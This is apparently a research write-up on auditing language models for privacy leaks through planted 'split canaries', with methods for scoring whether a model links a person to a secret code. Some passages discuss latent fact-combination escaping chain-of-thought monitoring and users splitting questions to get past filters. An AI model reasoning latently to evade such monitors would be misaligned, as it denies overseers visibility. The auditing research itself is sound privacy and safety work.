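Developers differ on whether to let a model attend across documents in the same training sequence. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) trains on sequences of about 16,000 tokens and uses an intra-document mask, which blocks this attention. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose developers left attention open between documents in different languages to help it learn connections between them. Masking can also slow training. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), it slowed training by 4% with the most efficient software, and by 32% and 52% with two alternatives.

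A developer who groups related documents could systematically put the canary's halves in the same training sequence, since both mention Oskel Freight. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that earlier research found such grouping works better than random packing. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that masking worked best for ordinary training data, but that open attention helped when neighboring documents were related, so models evidently can learn from a relevant neighbor.

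Random packing can also put both halves in the same training sequence. Suppose each half appears in 250 short documents, which makes 62,500 possible pairs. In a run of about 3.5 million sequences, the size used for the smaller model of Gaber and colleagues, a pair would share a sequence for fewer than one person in fifty. In a fine-tuning run with only 10,000 sequences, this would happen about six times per person.

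The safest solution is to plant the halves after packing. Chang and colleagues did this by putting each passage at the front of an existing sequence and cutting the same number of tokens from the end. An auditor can use this method to put the halves in different sequences, and preferably in different batches so that no single weight update involves both. If the developer packs the data after the auditor plants the documents, the auditor needs a record of the final sequences to check whether both halves of a secret ended up in the same one.

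### Invented and familiar bridges

Invented, unique names work best for a privacy canary, because the auditor then controls everything the model learns about them. But they make chaining harder, because chaining works best through entities the model already knows. Chaining apparently also requires practice in using the second fact, and the model can't have had any practice with a code that the auditor has just drawn at random.

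No single version of the canary solves this, but comparing three could show where the difficulty lies:

| Version | First half (planted) | Second half | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bridge, new fact | Varga uses Oskel Freight | Planted: Oskel Freight's gate code is 6038 | 13.29 bits |
| Familiar bridge, new fact | Varga's parcels pass through the Lisbon depot | Planted: the Lisbon depot's gate code is 6038 | 13.29 bits |
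| Familiar bridge, known fact | Varga's locker is marked "cobalt" | Public: cobalt's atomic number is 27 | 6.64 bits |

In the cobalt version, the auditor randomly assigns each person one of the first 100 chemical elements and asks for the atomic number of the element on their locker. A canary needs only one random link, which here is the assignment of elements to people. However, the auditor can't control the dose or wording of the second half, the element's atomic number. There is also no separate "second half only" arm, because the model knows the atomic numbers even in the "nothing" arm.

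The cobalt version should be the easiest, since it resembles the half-invented pairs that Llama 3 8B could sometimes chain. If a capable model fails even this version, the audit is probably not sensitive enough. If it succeeds with cobalt but not Lisbon, it probably has trouble using a newly learned second fact. If it succeeds with Lisbon but not Oskel Freight, the unfamiliar bridge is probably the obstacle. The two-hop experiments described earlier did not test the Lisbon version, because they used a familiar bridge only when the second fact was also familiar.

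Models may already associate familiar names with other facts. Gaber and colleagues made a second dataset about invented people with common first and last names. Models trained without any of these facts still answered 60% of the four-option questions correctly, compared to 34% for the main dataset, which mostly used made-up names. The researchers suspect this was because of real people with the same names or flaws in the questions. A random gate code is less vulnerable to these problems, even if the model associates Lisbon with certain numbers, such as its postcodes.

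Another option is to make the invented couriers familiar before testing. The auditor could plant background documents about Oskel Freight's office locations, van color and founder, along with some text that combines these facts. This would keep every relevant document under the auditor's control but require many more documents, and nobody knows how much background a model would need.

If an auditor can run only one version, the best choice depends on the purpose. Invented couriers give the clearest evidence when a model succeeds, but they would probably underestimate privacy risk. In a real leak, the bridge is often something the model has learned well, such as an employer, a hospital or a town, while the second fact is obscure. Of the three versions, Lisbon is the most similar to a real leak.

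## Scoring the combination and ruling out other explanations

After training, the auditor needs to know whether the model has connected Ilse Varga to 6038 or only learned that 6038 is one of the codes in the data. Exposure measured against all 10,000 codes doesn't distinguish between these cases. The scores and tests below are adaptations, like the split canary.

To keep the arithmetic simple, consider only the "halves apart" arm for now, and suppose it has 100 people instead of 20, each matched to a different courier.

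### Two candidate sets

The auditor asks "What is the gate code of Ilse Varga's courier?", calculates the log-perplexity of each possible four-digit answer, and ranks the true code twice:

> combined exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ (rank among all 10,000 codes)
>
> linking exposure = log₂ 100 − log₂ (rank among the 100 planted codes)

"Linking exposure" is a working label. Suppose the model gives the planted codes higher probabilities than all the others but hasn't linked any of them to a particular person. The correct code for a given person will then typically rank about 50th. Among all 10,000 codes, that rank gives an exposure of 7.6 bits, which would be good evidence of memorization for an ordinary canary. Among the 100 planted codes, it gives 1 bit, which is the chance level. Only the second comparison tests whether the model has linked the person to the code.

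| What the model has learned | Typical rank of the true code | Combined exposure | Linking exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000th of 10,000, 50th of 100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The 100 codes, but not whose they are | 50th in both | 7.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Ten codes that could be each person's | 5th in both | 11.0 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Each person's code | 1st in both | 13.3 bits | 6.6 bits |

The other candidates must be codes that the auditor planted as often as the true one and in the same kinds of text. Codes from the "nothing" arm never appeared in training, so if they were included, the model could favor the true code just because it had appeared there. The auditor should also draw the codes without replacement, because with 100 independent draws there is a 39% chance that at least two couriers would share a code.

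A model may also favor certain planted codes for everybody, perhaps because they appeared late in training, and these can outrank the right code. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting from each score the average score of that code across all 100 people. Jagielski recommends calibrating canary scores whenever possible because it can raise exposure significantly. This correction uses the other people in the audit for calibration, so it doesn't need a second model.

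### Reshuffling the matches

The scores form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each planted code. To find out whether the model knows the matching, the auditor counts the people whose own code ranks first in their row. The next step is to reshuffle the matching at random, so that Varga gets someone else's courier, and count again. After many reshuffles,

> p = (1 + reshuffles that score at least as high as the true matching) ÷ (1 + number of reshuffles)

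With 9,999 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. The procedure needs no further training or queries, because it only rearranges scores the auditor already has. It resembles the shuffled-name baseline from the hidden-city experiments, but it also shows how often chance would produce a result this good.

By chance, the model would rank the correct code first for an average of one person in 100. The Poisson approximation for rare events gives a probability of about 0.4% for five or more such hits. A model that had linked 10% of the people to their codes would get at least five hits about 99% of the time, and one that had linked 5% would do so about 70% of the time. The approximation assumes that the model's first choices differ from person to person. If the model ranked the same code first for everybody, every possible matching would produce exactly one hit. The reshuffling test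 accounts for this automatically.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why such a test is valid, treating permutation tests as tests of exchangeability, the condition that reordering the data would not change its distribution. The auditor drew the matching at random, so if the model has learned nothing about it, the true matching is no more likely to score well than a reshuffled one. The auditor must choose what to count before seeing the scores.

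Counting how many people's codes rank first misses weaker preferences, which the average linking exposure can detect. With 100 candidates, the average expected by chance is 1.40 bits, with a standard error of roughly 0.13 across 100 people. An average of 1.8 bits would therefore be about three standard errors above chance, even if hardly anyone's code ranked first.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier shuffling test, which compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their original order with the probability it gives to shuffled orders. A higher probability for the original order suggests that the model trained on the benchmark. The test has two weaknesses. A model may give higher probability to some orders even if it never saw the benchmark, such as orders that put duplicate questions side by side. The model also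 has to process every shuffled version, so very small p-values take a lot of compute. The paper addresses them by splitting the benchmark into pieces and comparing average log-probabilities within each piece. The courier test avoids the first weakness because the matching is random, and the second because reshuffling stored scores takes almost no compute.

The test can still produce a false positive if some pairs have a higher dose than others, because the model may give well-learned codes to well-learned people without having learned any of the links. The auditor should therefore reshuffle only among people whose halves have the same doses. Reporting only the best result from several wordings of the question can also produce a false positive, so an auditor who reports the best of ten should also take the best of ten for every reshuffle.

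A significant result means the model's answers depend on the matching. It doesn't rule out a leak, such as a document or training sequence that contained both halves, so the auditor still needs the text search and the sequence records. The auditor should also run the same test on the "second half only" arm, where linking exposure should be at chance because the training data never mentions those people's couriers.

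### When a failure counts

A model may fail the test because it hasn't learned one or both halves. The auditor should ask about each half separately ("Which courier does Ilse Varga use?" and "What is the gate code at Oskel Freight?") and treat a failure as evidence against integration only if the model knows both answers. If the model recalls each half for 80% of the people, and recall of one half is independent of recall of the other, only about 64 of the 100 people can be used to test integration.

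One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. The model must answer consistently when a question about the fact is reworded, and it must correctly answer the corresponding part of the main question when that part is asked separately. The first check removed 15–44% of the cases that passed the second. A study that used only the second check would have counted these cases as failures or successes of reasoning, even though the model did not reliably know the facts.

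Their results also show that models with similar recall can differ widely in how well they combine facts. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights gave stable answers to 88–90% of questions about the dates of historical events. The models were also asked which of two events came first. Among cases that passed both checks, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. These samples are small, and the models differ in more than their training method. The prompt also asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the models did not answer immediately. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the full set of tasks and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting problems, which is a good reason for an auditor to read some of the wrong answers.

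The auditor should use the recall checks only to interpret a failure. If the model links people to codes, it has evidently learned enough of both halves, even if it answered one of the separate questions incorrectly. The auditor should therefore run the reshuffling test on everyone.

If the model fails the test, an upper limit on its success rate is more informative than a verdict of failure. Suppose 80 people pass both checks and the model produces none of their codes. If the cases are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 4%. With only 20 people, the auditor could only rule out rates above about 14%.

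### Shortcuts and the kind of bridge

With real facts, a model can answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because it has often seen her name near those words, or because the United States is a common answer.

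The researchers built a set of questions called SOCRATES to prevent this. They excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, and removed cases where a model could guess the answer or exploit a partial match. They then measured latent composability, which is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly without written reasoning, counting only questions where it knows both facts. For the best models, this share was 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The models also formed an internal representation of the bridge more often for the kinds of questions they answered well.

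Random codes make most of this filtering unnecessary, because no web page can connect Varga to 6038 before the auditor plants the documents. But the kind of bridge still affects the result. If the same models' results can differ by a factor of sixteen depending on whether the bridge is a country or a year, an audit that uses only couriers can't give a general rate for integration. It would be better to spread the people across several kinds of bridge, such as towns, employers and dates, and report the rate for each separately.

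Results also depend on the type of combination. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on sums of two remembered numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equaled a similar sum, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. A model can recall the two numbers in a sum independently, but to name the element, it must use the result of one step in the next. This suggests that a current model may pass the sum version of a split canary, with its amber and blue codes, but fail the courier version. If so, the auditor should conclude that the model can combine planted facts but has trouble chaining them.

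### Immediate answers and written reasoning

The auditor should score immediate answers and written reasoning separately. For immediate answers, the grid of log-perplexities is enough. With written reasoning, the probability of a code depends on what the model has just written, so the auditor has to sample, for example by collecting 20 answers per person and counting how many give each planted code. These counts can replace the log-perplexities in the grid, and the reshuffling test works as before. The written steps also help explain errors. If the model names the wrong courier and then gives that courier's correct code, the error is in the first half, not in the connection.

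The immediate test should try more than one prompt, because failure on a single bare prompt is weak evidence that the model can't combine information from the documents. Small changes to the prompt can affect accuracy a lot. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, repeating the question five times raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

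For privacy, the relevant score is the higher of the two, since users can usually let a model reason in writing. Even a failure on both is only partly reassuring. If the model recalls both halves of the secret, anyone with access to it can ask for Varga's courier, then for that courier's gate code, and combine the answers themselves. The model's ability to combine them adds risk mainly when the person asking doesn't know which intermediate question to ask, or when a filter blocks one of the questions.

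For safety, the difference between the scores with and without written reasoning matters more. Balesni and colleagues note that many risks would be easier to manage if developers could reliably monitor the reasoning behind a model's decisions. A model that combines facts without writing out its reasoning would escape such monitoring. For a developer worried about hazardous knowledge, success with written reasoning is just as serious, because it means users can still get the conclusion after explicit statements of it have been removed from the training data.

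### What differential privacy guarantees

An audit can show that a model links facts, but if it finds no link, a better attack might still find one. Differentially private training limits how well any attack can do, and the limit for a split canary follows from the definition of differential privacy.

Suppose the sentence about Varga's courier appears in only one training record, and the auditor chose her courier at random from n possibilities. Without that record, nothing in the data bears on her choice, so any guess is right with probability 1/n. Let Dⱼ be the training data in which her record names courier j, D₀ the same data without her record, and Aⱼ the event that an attacker with the trained model picks courier j's code for her. For each j,

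> Pr[Aⱼ after training on Dⱼ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Aⱼ after training on D₀] + δ

The attacker can pick only one code, so the probabilities on the right add up to at most 1 across all the couriers. Averaging over the n equally likely couriers therefore gives

> probability of success ≤ e^ε ÷ n + δ

This uses ε rather than 2ε, the guarantee for a change to both halves. An attacker needs both halves, so removing either one reduces the attack to chance.

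The result is a special case of a bound in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). An attack's success is at most 1 − f(baseline), where the baseline is its success without the model and f is a curve describing the errors that any membership inference attack must make. A single pair of ε and δ gives a rough version of this curve, and the full curve can give a much tighter limit. For state-level data from the 2020 US Census, the upper limit on an attacker's gain over the baseline was more than 99 percentage points with a standard analysis and 52 with the full curve.

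The bound doesn't hold for the courier example as it stands, because each courier has exactly one customer. Someone who knew the other 99 matches could work out Varga's by elimination, even without her record. An auditor who wants to use the bound should draw each person's courier independently, so that two people can share one. The reshuffling test is still valid after this change.

Repetition weakens the limit quickly. If a half appears in k records, removing it means changing all k, so kε replaces ε and the small δ term also grows. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. These would be the limits on an attacker's success at naming Varga's code if such a model had trained on the courier documents:

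| Records that contain the half | Limit from the courier half (n = 100) | Limit from the code half (n = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 3 | None | 4% |
| 4 | None | 30% |
| 5 or more | None | None |

The last column assumes that the auditor also draws each code independently. Both limits apply, so an attacker's success can't exceed the lower one. Even if a courier's code appeared on a thousand web pages, an attacker's success would stay below 7.4% if Varga's courier were mentioned only once. Sinha and McKenna write informally that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. That is a little too strong for a secret with 100 possible values, since 7.4% is about seven times chance, though a real attack may do much worse than the limit.

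Pooled canaries get much less protection. If at least 56 records each contain a weak clue to one of 100 cities, the combined guarantee is 56ε or more, and the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.08. Training a useful model with an ε that small would be very difficult. Sinha and McKenna accept that their model can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

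Tests of the model support this. Google prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, chosen without regard to repetition, and detected no memorization. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* instead used passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a larger Google model trained without differential privacy. Its exact completions included the second half of a hash. Google has not published the training data, so outsiders don't know how often the model saw each passage. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences.

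In a planted audit, the auditor knows how many records contain each half. With real text, the auditor often can't establish this. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) warns that near-duplicates can have a large cumulative effect even under a strong guarantee, and that passages with similar meanings but different wording are hard to detect. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that differential privacy requires a clear boundary around each secret, which language rarely provides. Kulynych and colleagues note that if the protected unit is a document, their bound describes the risk to that document, not to the person it concerns.

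### What each pattern of results supports

The table below assumes that the auditor has checked the training data for leaks. "Linking" means a significant result in the reshuffling test.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High combined exposure, linking exposure at chance | The model learned the list of codes but shows no sign of knowing whose they are |
| Linking in immediate answers | The model combined the halves without written reasoning, so a monitor would have nothing to read |
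| Linking only with written reasoning | Users can obtain the combined secret, but the steps may be visible to a monitor |
| No linking, and the model fails to recall one or both halves | No conclusion about integration |
| No linking, and the "halves together" arm also fails | The audit is probably too insensitive to detect integration |
| No linking in either mode, but the model recalls both halves and succeeds when they are in the prompt | Evidence against integration for this kind of fact, dose and model, with an upper limit on the success rate |
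| Linking with the sum version but not the courier version | The model can combine planted facts, but chaining is the obstacle |
| Linking through cobalt or Lisbon but not through invented couriers | The model can chain through familiar bridges, so the failure with couriers says little about real leaks |
| Apparent linking in the "second half only" arm | A leak or an error in the test |

The sixth row is the strongest negative result available, and it may still not apply to facts that a model learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues found that models could sometimes chain an invented fact with a real one, although they failed with two invented facts. In the experiments of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues found that models began to answer new two-hop questions as they came to represent the bridge in the same way, whichever fact had led to it. A real employer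 or town appears in many contexts, which gives a model many chances to form such a representation. Oskel Freight appears in only two kinds of document. (Applying the finding to planted couriers is an inference.)

Pretraining may also give models practice at combining ordinary facts, which they don't get with planted ones. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* leaves open whether long, ordinary documents that mention related facts together could provide this practice. How well known the facts are also matters. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of the two-hop questions correctly, but 52% of a subset about more prominent facts.

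None of this means that models combine pretraining facts reliably. In *ImplicitHop*, models often failed two-hop questions even though they knew both facts. A failure on planted facts probably understates what a model can do with familiar ones, but nobody has measured by how much.

A positive result may overstate the risk to a real person, because the auditor may have planted each half in 250 varied documents, while a real person's courier might appear in one or two. To estimate that person's risk, the auditor would have to lower the dose of the first half until the model stops linking the two, while keeping the dose of the second half high enough for the model to recall the code.
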